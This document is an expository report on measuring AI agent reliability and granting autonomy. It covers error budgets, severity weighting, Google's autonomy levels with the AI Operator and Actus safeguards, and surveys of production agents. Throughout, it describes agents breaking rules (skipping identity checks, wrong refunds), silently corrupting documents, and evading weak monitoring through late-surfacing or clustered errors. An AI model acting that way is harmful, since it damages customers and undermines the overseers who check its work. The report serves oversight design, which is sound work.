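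Most agents handled faults and changed formats well but paraphrases poorly, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. The fault test may have been mild. In their published code outline, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If 20% of calls failed at first, only about 2% of all calls would have given the agent a lasting fault (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

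The most relevant result for the refund agent comes from the safety analysis of τ-bench, where wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation in every model tested.

### Why safety stays out of the average

An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%. Averaging its safety score with good scores for consistency and robustness would make the agent look like a sound choice. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety.

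The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4%. Few companies would consider one payment to a stranger's account only as bad as four minor errors.

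Rabanser and colleagues also found that most violations were of low or moderate severity, probably in part because of the scale they used. They told the judging model to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10 and call it "high", but they counted everything from 5.5 to 8 as medium when they calculated harm.

The researchers acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge and that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each of the 26 airline tasks is worth nearly four percentage points. They also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the results, and the results might differ with another. Where possible, they turned off the randomness in a model's answers, so an agent at normal settings may be less consistent than they found. The newest models in the study were about six months old by December 2026.

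### Would a good enough model make this unnecessary?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, so accuracy alone doesn't measure reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make the extra measurements unnecessary only at 100% accuracy, which models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. An agent that was right every time would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report full confidence in every answer.

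They are right, but the objection applies more strongly to their own scores than they acknowledge. As accuracy rises, the possible range of the consistency score narrows, from 0.64–1 at 90% accuracy to 0.98–1 at 99.5%. Two refund agents that both meet the target would get nearly identical consistency scores, even if one made all its 100 mistakes on gift-card orders and the other made them at random. At that accuracy, a company learns more from reading the 100 mistakes than from calculating the score.

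Even very capable models are inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be correct every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. They could solve every group of related questions at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but didn't apply it reliably.

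Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. A refund agent that looks at photographs of damaged goods would depend on this skill.

The exam can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, and they excluded tasks with tools or several turns. However, their results cover newer models than the Princeton study does and give some reason to expect faster progress. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. Some of that progress was to be expected, because the researchers chose the questions in May and June from ones that models of the time had failed.

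### Failures that nobody notices

A silent failure occurs when an agent delivers finished work that looks right but isn't. All the measures above depend on someone catching these failures.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found a way to catch a model's mistakes without having an expert check each result. They gave a model a real document and asked for a change that can be undone, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, they asked for the reverse, in this case merging the files back into one list in order of date. If the model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original. Any difference in meaning is damage. The researchers wrote a separate program to measure it for each of 52 fields of work, so that a changed quantity in a recipe counts but a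 reordered list of ingredients doesn't.

They tested 19 models on ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 was 50%. Results depended on the field. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with almost no damage, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Companies that have seen agents do well in software may therefore not get the same results in accounting.

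About 80% of the total damage came from a few large failures rather than many small errors. In most round trips the document came back nearly intact, but in one or two the model lost 10% or more of it at once. These failures were much more common in some documents than in others. For GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had a large failure in the first round trip. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. The simple compounding formula overestimates the failure rate here, as expected when errors cluster in difficult cases.

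A short trial would have missed much of this decline. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same, at 91.5 and 91.1. After 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1. Better models also made errors that are harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice from the document's length, while the best ones mostly altered it.

Giving four of the models tools to read files, write files and run code made the results slightly worse, by six points on average. Laban and colleagues note that their set-up was basic. After the paper drew attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the work as a stress test that doesn't measure task success or users' experience, and added that production systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. This is a fair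 caveat to the 25% figure, but it applies only to companies that have built such checks.

Newer models probably do better. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But the weakness on long tasks also appeared in *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit files in their original formats. Performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of changes over many steps.

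### What an operator can count

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents in general, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of tasks an agent will meet. But a company whose agent does one job, such as handling refunds, can write down what a correct refund is and check its records to see what customers ask for.

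The basic indicator is the share of acceptable outcomes. In τ-bench, software checks whether the airline's database is in the correct state after each conversation. A live service has no record of the correct outcomes, so a clerk has to judge a sample of decisions against the refund policy. The sample should be random rather than drawn from complaints, because customers who receive too little write in but most of those who receive too much don't. If half of the 100 bad decisions are overpayments, complaints may never reveal more than 50.

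A benchmark's answer key also needs checking. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose for all the agents, and nearly all of them also scored better on safety and calibration. Errors in the answer key had caused good decisions that the agents made with confidence to be marked as mistakes.

Corrections are easier to collect, since the company's systems already record when a clerk reverses a refund or changes the amount. But a low correction rate can mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is checking its work. Reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied left fewer comments as their workload grew, so a company that counted only comments would have concluded that the work was improving. The correction rate is informative only alongside the number of decisions that people examined.

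The company should track rule violations separately from task success, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the right result. In an example from the Princeton study, a caller volunteers a booking number and the agent skips the identity check. No harm follows because the caller is the real customer, but a thief who guessed a booking number could get access the same way. The rules checked on τ-bench would suit a refund agent with little change: pay the correct amount, verify who is asking, take no destructive action that the customer didn't request, keep other customers' data private, and don't bend the policy in response to pleas or threats. The company should list violations by severity rather than add them up, for the same reason that the Princeton average excludes safety.

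Escalations are the cases that the agent passes to a human. A high escalation rate means the agent saves little work, and a low one may mean that it doesn't recognise difficult cases, so the rate is hard to interpret without checking which cases the agent passed on. Suppose the refund agent would get 100 of its 20,000 decisions wrong, and it escalates 1,000 of the 20,000. If it picks those at random, clerks will catch about five of the mistakes. If it recognises difficult cases well enough for clerks to catch 60, the 19,000 decisions it keeps contain only 40 mistakes, a failure rate of 0.2%. Checking which cases the agent escalates is therefore another way to measure discrimination, using the company's own cases.

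These four counts don't measure whether the agent is consistent, because it normally handles each customer's request only once. To test consistency, the company can run a few hundred past requests several times each, in different wordings, on a copy of the system where no money moves. The set should include some of the longest and messiest cases, since the Microsoft results suggest that an agent's performance on short cases is a poor predictor of its performance on these.

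## How does an error budget work when the agent makes the decisions?

An organisation can apply an error budget to an agent in two ways. It can treat the agent as a service with its own objective and count the agent's bad decisions, as the company does with its refund agent. Or it can treat the agent as another source of change to an existing service and count any failures the agent causes against that service's budget.

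### Whose budget does the agent spend?

Suppose the refund company has another agent that maintains its website, and the website's error budget is 3,000 failed requests in four weeks. If the agent changes a setting and 1,500 pages fail to load, it has used half the budget, even if this was its only mistake in 10,000 actions. A bigger mistake automatically uses more of the budget, and the company can use the monitoring it already has. But that monitoring won't detect it if the agent publishes the wrong price for a product, because every page still loads.

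The agent and the engineers share one error budget, so the company has to work out how much each has used. Google does this for causes of failure. In one example, a bad release uses 13% of a service's four-week budget and a database failure uses 65%. But the database has failed only once in five years, while bad releases happen two or three times a year, so releases use roughly twice as much of the budget over time. A company that labels every change with its author can compare its agent and its engineers in the same way.

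Sharing a budget also raises the question of whether an agent should lose permissions because an engineer's release used up the budget. Google describes two views on the equivalent question for teams. Some people think a team should keep releasing if another team's system caused the failure, and others think it should stop releasing anyway to avoid making things worse.

A low error budget is a reason to hold back risky actions by anyone, but not necessarily a reason to trust an agent less. The risk check that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe at Google takes the budget into account before each agent action. If an engineer's mistake used up most of the budget, that is not evidence of how reliable the agent is, so the agent should get its old permissions back once the budget recovers.

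The refund agent needs its own objective because its mistakes don't make any other service fail. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for software that monitors agents, sets objectives for the agents themselves. By default, it requires an agent to complete 99.5% of its tasks successfully over 30 days, the same target as the refund agent's. It sets separate targets for choosing the right tool, cost per task and compliance with policy.

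### The CASE rule

The CASE framework of Telukunta and colleagues assigns a different discipline to each scale at which agents work. It uses control theory for a single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for people overseeing agents, and engineering operations for a whole fleet. The error budget belongs to engineering operations. Its formula is the usual one, with decisions as the events:

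B = (1 − SLO) × N

Here B is the budget and N is the number of decisions. A second formula makes the agent's autonomy depend on how much budget remains:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

The agent's autonomy at time t is a(t), and g is any function that never decreases as the remaining error budget increases. The agent's autonomy shrinks as the budget is spent, and the agent is given no more autonomy once the budget is used up.

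Telukunta and colleagues don't specify g any further, and simply giving an agent more autonomy when it has more budget left would work badly. If the budget resets every 30 days, a new agent starts with all 100 permitted mistakes unused, so it gets the most autonomy when the company knows least about it. An agent that is exactly on target will have 50 left on day 15 and 10 on day 27, so it would lose autonomy every month for making mistakes at the rate the company agreed to accept. Using the burn rate instead of the remaining budget prevents this monthly loss, and requiring a minimum track record before widening autonomy prevents a new agent from starting with the most.

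The rule can also make autonomy swing back and forth. When clerks start checking the agent's decisions, fewer mistakes reach customers and the budget recovers. The company then removes the checks and the mistakes return, because the agent hasn't improved. To prevent this, the company should keep scoring what the agent proposed before a clerk corrected it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of an agent's outputs that needed a human correction. When the share for one skill passes a threshold, the agent automatically loses autonomy in that skill. Using a rate keeps ordinary variation from repeatedly changing the agent's status.

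### The refund agent runs out on day 17

Suppose the company finds 60 bad decisions in the refund agent's first 10 days, out of about 6,667. The failure rate is 0.9% and the objective permits 0.5%, so the burn rate is 1.8. At this rate the budget of 100 bad decisions runs out on day 17 (30 ÷ 1.8 = 16.7). By day 30 the agent would have made 180 bad decisions.

On day 10 the company can still avoid this. It has 40 permitted mistakes left for 20 days, or two a day, while the agent is making six. If the mistakes are spread at random, clerks would have to check two-thirds of all decisions, about 444 a day, and catch every mistake in them. But if 45 of the 60 mistakes so far involved gift-card orders, the company could send only gift-card orders to clerks. The agent would then make about 1.5 mistakes a day on the rest and finish the month with 90 mistakes.

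If the company does nothing until day 17, its policy has to be stricter. Under the CASE rule, it gives the agent no new permissions and should already have returned some decisions to clerks. A freeze like the one in Thurgood's example policy would also stop changes to the agent's model, instructions and tools, except those that fix the fault. In a rolling 30-day window, the mistakes from day 1 count until day 31, so the restrictions would last about two weeks even if the agent made no more mistakes.

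Microsoft lists four possible actions for when the budget runs out:

- **Alert**, the default, tells someone but changes nothing else.
- **Freezing deployments** stops new versions, while the current one goes on making six mistakes a day.
- **Throttling** gives the agent fewer cases, but it gets the same proportion of them wrong.
- **Breaking the circuit** stops the agent completely until a person resets it, which leaves clerks with about 667 cases a day.

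None of these sends only gift-card orders to a clerk. A company that wants to adjust autonomy by type of decision, as the CASE rule is meant to do, has to add that itself.

Microsoft's default warnings, set at burn rates of 2 and 10 over 24 hours, might not help much before day 17 either. For the refund agent, a burn rate of 2 means seven bad decisions in a day. If the agent averages six a day and they occur at random, the count will reach seven on about two days in five. Someone who sees the warning come and go could easily take it for noise, even though the ten-day total shows a clear problem.

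### Counting serious mistakes more heavily

So far, a refund that is a few cents short has used as much budget as a payment to a stranger. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes multiplying each failure by a weight: 0.5 for low severity, 1 for medium, 2 for high and 3 for critical. The permitted weighted total per 1,000 requests is 1 for decisions about credit or medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The customer-service figure equals the refund agent's 0.5%.

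The same 60 mistakes can then produce very different results:

| The 60 bad decisions in 10 days | Weighted total | Burn rate | Budget runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 60 | 1.8 | Day 17 |
| 60 low | 30 | 0.9 | Not within 30 days |
| 40 low, 12 medium, 6 high, 2 critical | 50 | 1.5 | Day 20 |
| 10 low, 20 medium, 20 high, 10 critical | 95 | 2.85 | Day 11 |

Agents seem to differ in this way. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared 21 open-weight language models on 10,000 questions, rating the severity of each error from 0 to 4. Models with the same accuracy differed substantially in how severe their errors were, and differences in error rate did not explain 64.5% of the variation between models. The kind of error also changed with severity. Most minor errors involved retrieving the wrong information, while 39% of the severe ones were fabrications.

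Bajaj's weights are probably too close together. A payment to a stranger counts as much as six refunds that are each a few cents short, and few companies would consider these equally bad. The weights also do little to limit serious errors in a service that makes many decisions. In Bajaj's example, a credit service makes one critical and one high-severity error in 100,000 decisions, for a weighted total of 5. Bajaj reports that this uses half the budget, but the formula gives 5%, because the budget for 100,000 decisions is 100. The service could make 33 critical errors in a month without exceeding that budget.

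For many refund mistakes, the company could add up the money it lost instead of choosing weights. Other harms, such as exposing a customer's address, have no obvious price. For these, it could adapt the categories in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which sorts software errors by their consequences. Cosmetic faults are low, faults with contained effects are medium, and the high category includes silent data corruption, bypassed permissions and irreversible deletion. The company should set its weights before it sees the month's mistakes, because afterward the manager who wants to give the agent more autonomy has a reason to argue that each mistake was minor.

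### Money, risk and human attention

An error budget limits how much can go wrong, but a company may run out of money or staff time before it uses up its error budget. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Happy Bhati proposes limiting an agent's autonomy with three budgets: money, risk and human attention. The money budget covers models, tools and computing. The risk budget covers how large a failure could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much of the error budget it would use. The attention budget covers the time people spend answering the agent's questions, approving its work and repairing its mistakes.

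Bhati expresses the choice as an objective function. For each task, the organisation picks the plan p that maximises

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

A plan p specifies which model to use, what it may do and how to check it. E[V(p)] is the expected value of the finished work, C(p) is the money and computing the plan uses, E[L(p)] is the expected loss from failures, and H(p) is the expected human attention. The organisation sets the weights λ, μ and ν, which determine how much the last three terms matter. It must also rule out any plan that breaks its security rules, policies or service objectives, however valuable the plan is.

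The refund agent's tightest limit could easily be the time clerks have to check its decisions, which the error budget alone wouldn't show. If mistakes are random, clerks need to check 444 decisions a day from day 10. If they have time for only 200, the company must hire more clerks, make customers wait or find a pattern in the mistakes.

The formula oversimplifies human attention, though. It assigns the same cost to the 444th check of the day as to the first, but the study by He and colleagues suggests that people tend to check less carefully when they have too much to review. A plan that relies on tired clerks will therefore have larger expected losses than a company would estimate from clerks working at a normal pace.

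### What has anyone tried?

Google has used error budgets for ordinary services for many years, but there is much less evidence for using them to set an agent's autonomy.

Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms behind their principles in large companies, but they report no results for the budget rule, and their studies of 62 agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments don't test it. All 35 deployments fell into the lowest of their five maturity bands, while adjusting autonomy to a live error budget belongs to the highest. The researchers scored the deployments from public documents and treated missing evidence as missing capability, so some companies may do more than they disclose.

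Microsoft's *Agent SRE* is working software in public preview. Its 1,257 automated tests check whether the code does what its developers intended, but Microsoft gives no data on whether agents cause less harm when companies use it.

agent.ceo, a vendor, describes a monthly budget for its own agents. An agent that runs out enters "conservative mode", in which it can use only prompts with a documented success rate of at least 95%, can't use new tools and needs a manager's approval for unusual tasks. This is close to the CASE rule, but the company's own description is weak evidence that it works.

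The other proposals are designs. Bhati calls the three-part budget a hypothesis, and Bajaj supplies a calculator and an invented example for the severity weights. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (November 2026) still lists service contracts for agents among the open research problems. Such a contract would have to state how much uncertainty is tolerable, how much of the work someone validates, and what limits the cost when an agent retries or delegates a task. None of these sources shows that companies extend autonomy better with an error budget than by relying on experienced managers.

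### Some harms don't average out

An error budget counts all failures equally, at least within a severity grade. This is reasonable for web pages that fail to load, but 199 correct refunds don't make up for one that empties an account. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 coding-agent failures (60%) as high or critical severity, and some caused irreversible damage. That share is probably too high for failures in general, because people are more likely to report serious ones, but it is still unsafe for a budget to assume that mistakes are minor.

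Bhati's formula doesn't solve this by itself because it uses expected loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million counts as only $1. Preventing disasters depends on Bhati's separate rules.

The best reply is to keep such harms out of the budget and prohibit them, much as Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average. Microsoft sets its default target for policy compliance at 100%, which leaves an error budget of zero. In one of its example configurations, a single violation by a new agent version triggers a rollback to the previous one. But the rollback happens after the violation, so it can't recover money that is already gone.

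A technical restriction can stop the action itself. Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems, so that the controls are outside the agent's reach and prohibited actions fail. The agent receives authority for one task at a time and loses it when the task ends. The refund company could make its payment system send money only to the card that paid for the order, and reject anything above $500 without a clerk's approval. Its agent then couldn't pay a stranger a large sum, even if it badly misread a request.

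Prohibitions work only for harms the company can describe in advance. The payment system would still accept 300 mistaken $20 refunds as long as each went to the right card. The error budget is more useful for mistakes like these, which are too varied to forbid but small enough to correct.

### Failures can arrive together

The forecast for day 17 assumes that the agent keeps making six mistakes a day, but one faulty instruction could raise that rate overnight. If the agent starts misreading the deadline for returns, and one request in ten depends on that deadline, the agent will make about 67 bad decisions in a day and use two-thirds of the month's budget.

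Mistakes can also spread between agents. Telukunta and colleagues imagine an agent that mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this where other agents will read it. Those agents then lock accounts and isolate devices, while the dashboards show each agent working normally. The researchers want companies to keep k, the average number of further errors that each error causes, below 1. If k stays constant, one initial error leads to 1/(1 − k) errors in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. With k at 0.9, ten initial errors would use up the refund company's whole budget.

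A second AI system could check the refund agent's decisions. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, independently of how the agent made it, the failure rate falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. The reduction is smaller if both systems misread the refund policy in the same way, which is more likely if they use the same model. Google warns against assuming independence for servers too. Two locations that each work 99.9% of the time would together reach 99.9999% if they failed independently, but they almost always share something that can make both fail. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models for critical work, or checking that the systems fail independently.

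These are reasons to add faster safeguards to the monthly budget. Google's threshold for paging an engineer, 2% of the budget in an hour, won't work here because it is only two bad refunds, which an agent exactly on target would reach by chance about six times a month. A cap on the total amount refunded per hour would be more useful because it limits the damage before anyone has judged the decisions.

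The company can also group mistakes by cause. Thurgood's policy sets the postmortem threshold at 20% of the budget, which would be just over 20 refund mistakes with the same cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the policy also requires the team to plan work on it for the next quarter. Mistakes with a shared cause are dangerous, but a single fix may remove all of them.

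### Mistakes can surface late

The company can only count mistakes it has found. Suppose the agent makes 60 bad decisions in 10 days, but customers discover half of them only weeks later, when they read their card statements. On day 10 the company knows of 30, so it calculates a burn rate of 0.9 and concludes that the agent is within budget. The CASE rule would then let the company give the agent more autonomy, although the true burn rate is 1.8.

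Late discovery seems to be common. Bajaj examined 36 publicly documented incidents and classified 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The collection is small and includes cases such as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which wasn't an AI agent, so 53% isn't a good estimate for agents. But the incidents show that a lack of complaints in the first few weeks isn't strong evidence that a system works.

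Checking a random sample of decisions soon after the agent makes them would reveal many of these mistakes earlier. The company should also count each mistake on the day the agent made the decision, not the day someone found it, and recalculate past burn rates when it finds new mistakes. If most bad refunds surface within three weeks, the company should wait at least three weeks after a period ends before using its results to widen the agent's autonomy. This slows the process, but results used sooner will leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet.

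### A budget can become a quota

A team at Google with error budget left can use it on a risky release and get a new feature, but a company gains nothing when its agent issues a wrong refund. If the agent finishes the month with 40 permitted mistakes unused, 40 more customers got the right amount, and the company would be foolish to treat those mistakes as an allowance. At most, it can use the remaining budget to try the agent on another type of refund.

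A fixed reset date makes the temptation worse. At agent.ceo, the budget resets on the first of each month, and the company says its agents "can be bold" early in the month. But customers mind a wrong refund as much on the second as on the thirtieth. With the rolling window that Google recommends, a bad week counts against the budget for four weeks, so agents don't get a fresh allowance for mistakes on a set date.

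People can also game the formula, because the budget grows with the number of decisions. If the company splits each refund into two decisions, one on whether to pay and one on how much, it doubles the budget without helping any customer. If it adds 20,000 very easy requests, it gains another 100 permitted mistakes, and the agent can make all of them on hard requests. Google sets separate objectives for different classes of request, and the refund company could do the same for gift-card orders, damaged goods and large amounts. It should also have someone other than the agent's manager decide which refunds were wrong.

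Even without gaming, an allowance can hide worsening performance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared a model with a compressed version of itself in 456 simulated telecom customer-service cases. The compressed model made more failed tool calls, but the two models' final scores were statistically equivalent. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per case, and the agent usually recovered before reaching the limit. Similarly, the refund agent could go from 20 mistakes a month to 80 without exceeding its budget. The company needs to investigate such an increase even though the policy doesn't yet require action.

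### The clerks make mistakes too

If the company stops the agent on day 17, clerks have to make the roughly 8,900 decisions left in the month. The agent would get about 80 of them wrong at its current rate. If clerks are wrong 0.4% of the time, they will make 36 mistakes, and the company is right to stop the agent. If they are wrong 1.5% of the time, they will make 133, and stopping the agent will harm more customers than leaving it running.

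The company should therefore measure its clerks the same way as the agent, by mixing their decisions in one sample and hiding who made each one. It should measure the clerks at the workload they would have after a stop, since 667 extra cases a day may lead them to make more mistakes. If their normal error rate is 1.5%, the company has never met a 99.5% objective. It might still want the agent to meet that objective, but it can't assume that the clerks will meet it if they take the work back.

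Google suggests loosening an objective when a service misses it but customers are satisfied and the service needs little manual work. This advice is risky for refunds, because customers who are refunded too much will probably be satisfied.

The company also needs to compare how serious the mistakes are. Under Bajaj's weights, the clerks' 133 mistakes would count as 67 if they were all minor, and the agent's 80 would count as 127 if they had the most serious mix in the table above. In that case, the company would have good reason to stop the agent, even though the clerks make more mistakes.

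## What steps lie between human approval and full autonomy?

An organisation can hand work over to an agent one part at a time. The agent might diagnose problems long before it is allowed to fix them, and carry out approved repairs before it is allowed to choose repairs itself. Google has published a five-level scheme for doing this in its own operations. The most important step is letting the agent act without anyone approving each action first. Google has taken that step only for minor incidents. Most organisations surveyed in 2026 either hadn't taken it or had taken it for a few routine actions.

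### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide incident handling into five functions. Monitoring means noticing that something is wrong, and investigating means finding the likely cause. Approving means deciding to go ahead with a proposed repair, and acting means carrying it out. Self-direction means planning a series of steps and changing the plan if one fails.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Act | Self-direct |
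| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Under Google's written definition of L0, monitoring is also a human job, but software has raised alerts for decades, so the table is probably closer to what happens in practice.

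At the refund company, a clerk at L0 reads each request and pays the refund. At L1, the agent looks up the order and recommends an amount, and the clerk enters the payment. At L2, the agent prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk approves. At L3, it pays certain kinds of refund without asking. At L4, it could also handle a whole dispute by itself, for example by offering a replacement, switching to a partial refund if the customer refuses, and deciding when to close the case.

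At L2 the agent carries out repairs but can't approve them. This saves the engineer the manual work and leaves the judgement with a person, which makes sense because agents are better at collecting evidence than at interpreting it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), who works on reliability at Anthropic, describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causation from correlation. For example, if errors rise just after a release, the cause may be the release or a surge in traffic at the same time. An agent that wrongly blames the release wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time at L1, but at L3 it rolls back a healthy release while the errors continue.

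### What an agent needs before each step

Moving from L0 to L1 takes little more than having and using the tools. An agent that only reads data can mislead people, but it can't break anything itself. For this reason, Matt Zelesko, who leads SRE at Google, wants "really broad experimentation" with AI for investigation (Google, *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*).

For L2, Google wants more confidence that the agent proposes the right repairs and needs a safe way for the agent to carry them out. Google requires any agent that works with production to have its own identity and to get permissions only when it needs them, instead of borrowing an engineer's standing access. Software limits how often the agent can act, and every tool it uses must support a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without changing anything. The identity requirement would prohibit the shared permissions that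 Amazon employees described in the Kiro incident.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move from L2 to L3 critical because the agent will change live systems without anyone's prior approval. Google allows it only for specific, well-defined situations. The agent must first show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on past incidents for which experts have verified the right answer. The test is stricter for actions that are riskier to take unsupervised. Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires.

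Moving from L2 to L3 can let more bad repairs into production even if the agent gets no worse. Suppose an agent proposes 200 repairs a month and ten of them are wrong. At L2, automatic checks stop six of the ten and engineers reject three of the remaining four, so one bad repair reaches production. At L3, without the engineers' review, all four do. The bad proposals that engineers reject at L2 are therefore a good forecast of the extra failures to expect at L3, and they are the most useful evidence an organisation can record at L2.

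To reach L4, an agent has to resolve complicated incidents that no playbook covers, notice when its own action has made things worse, and try something else. This is much harder to test because an agent with ten possible repairs has 1,000 possible three-step sequences to check, compared with ten single actions.

### One repair from alert to result

Suppose a service starts returning errors in one of Google's cells, which are large groups of machines. The alert goes to AI Operator, an agent Google designed to respond first. AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents. Engineers can watch its reasoning and redirect it. If it can't find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it passes the incident and its findings to an engineer.

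In this case AI Operator concludes that the machines are at fault and proposes draining the cell, which means sending its traffic elsewhere. It can't drain the cell directly, so it sends a request, called EvaluateAction, to a separate execution service named Actus. Actus, which has a list of permitted repairs, fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.

Actus then does a dry run of the plan, confirms that an open incident justifies the repair, and looks for other actions under way that might conflict with it. For a drain, it also verifies that there is enough capacity and limits how many such actions can happen across Google. These checks are fixed rules that apply equally to requests from people.

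Whether a drain is safe also depends on when it happens. It might be low-risk on a normal day but dangerous at a regional peak, when the other cells have little room for extra traffic. Google's general risk assessment therefore considers the time of day, current deployments, other incidents and the error budget. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't include the error budget in their list of Actus's checks, and they don't say how low it must fall before it affects a decision.

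If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Otherwise it drains the cell, then keeps checking whether the operation succeeded while AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the incident continues, AI Operator investigates again and works out a different repair. That is close to Google's definition of L4, which includes trying alternatives when the first action fails, so the boundary between the top two levels is less clear than it appears in the table.

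Engineers also have a "Red Button" that lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions from all agents at once.

The main strength of this design is that a mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't lead straight to an action. The refund company could copy it by having the agent submit each refund to a payment service, which would confirm that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the refund isn't more than the customer paid.

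These checks can establish that an action is safe, but not that it will fix the problem. If AI Operator identifies the wrong cell as faulty and the other cells have plenty of spare capacity, the drain may pass every check and do no harm, but the outage will continue. The downgrade also depends on a risk score that can be wrong. Because abnormal conditions trigger the downgrade, a large outage could send engineers many requests at once, when they have the least time to read them. The Red Button would then stop further actions, but it wouldn't reverse earlier ones.

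### How far Google has gone

In Google's 2025 podcast *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria explained that the team's agents typically had to ask a person before changing production. In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas still described a "copilot, not autopilot" that required an engineer to confirm each change (*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*). They expected this to change as Google gained confidence in its agents.

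By May 2026, Papapanagiotou and colleagues were reporting that AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. But in the 2026 podcast, Zelesko wanted a human in the loop for repairs "at this point" and said the types of action open to agents were fairly limited. Perhaps Zelesko was describing the general rule and minor incidents are exceptions, but either way, L3 at Google is probably still narrow in scope.

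It is also hard to tell how well AI Operator works, because Google is describing its own system and publishes no failure rate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run "across thousands of incidents", but they don't say in how many it acted alone or made things worse. Those thousands may also be a small share of Google's incidents, since Haria mentioned 1,000 a day as a plausible figure for the company. The paper is useful as a design to copy, but other companies can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect.

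### What most operators did in 2025

Few companies have anything like Actus. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary teams run agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot.

Of the 60 systems with data on how long they worked alone, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had people set the order of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so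 in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the live system.

Pan and colleagues noticed a paradox in their results. Builders named reliability as their biggest problem, yet their agents were already in use. The explanation is that teams had limited what an unreliable agent could damage:

- **Read-only access.** One agent investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change production.
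- **Sandboxes.** Some agents can write and edit, but software checks their work before it goes live.
- **Restricted tools.** One team gave its agent a simplified set of commands that hides the details of the production system.
- **Internal users.** Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and several teams released agents internally first because mistakes there cost less and experts were close by.

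In Google's terms, the read-only agent is at L1, and an agent that waits for approval before it acts is at L2.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops employees from using the agent to see files they couldn't open themselves, but the agent can still delete a live system if the employee using it has permission to.

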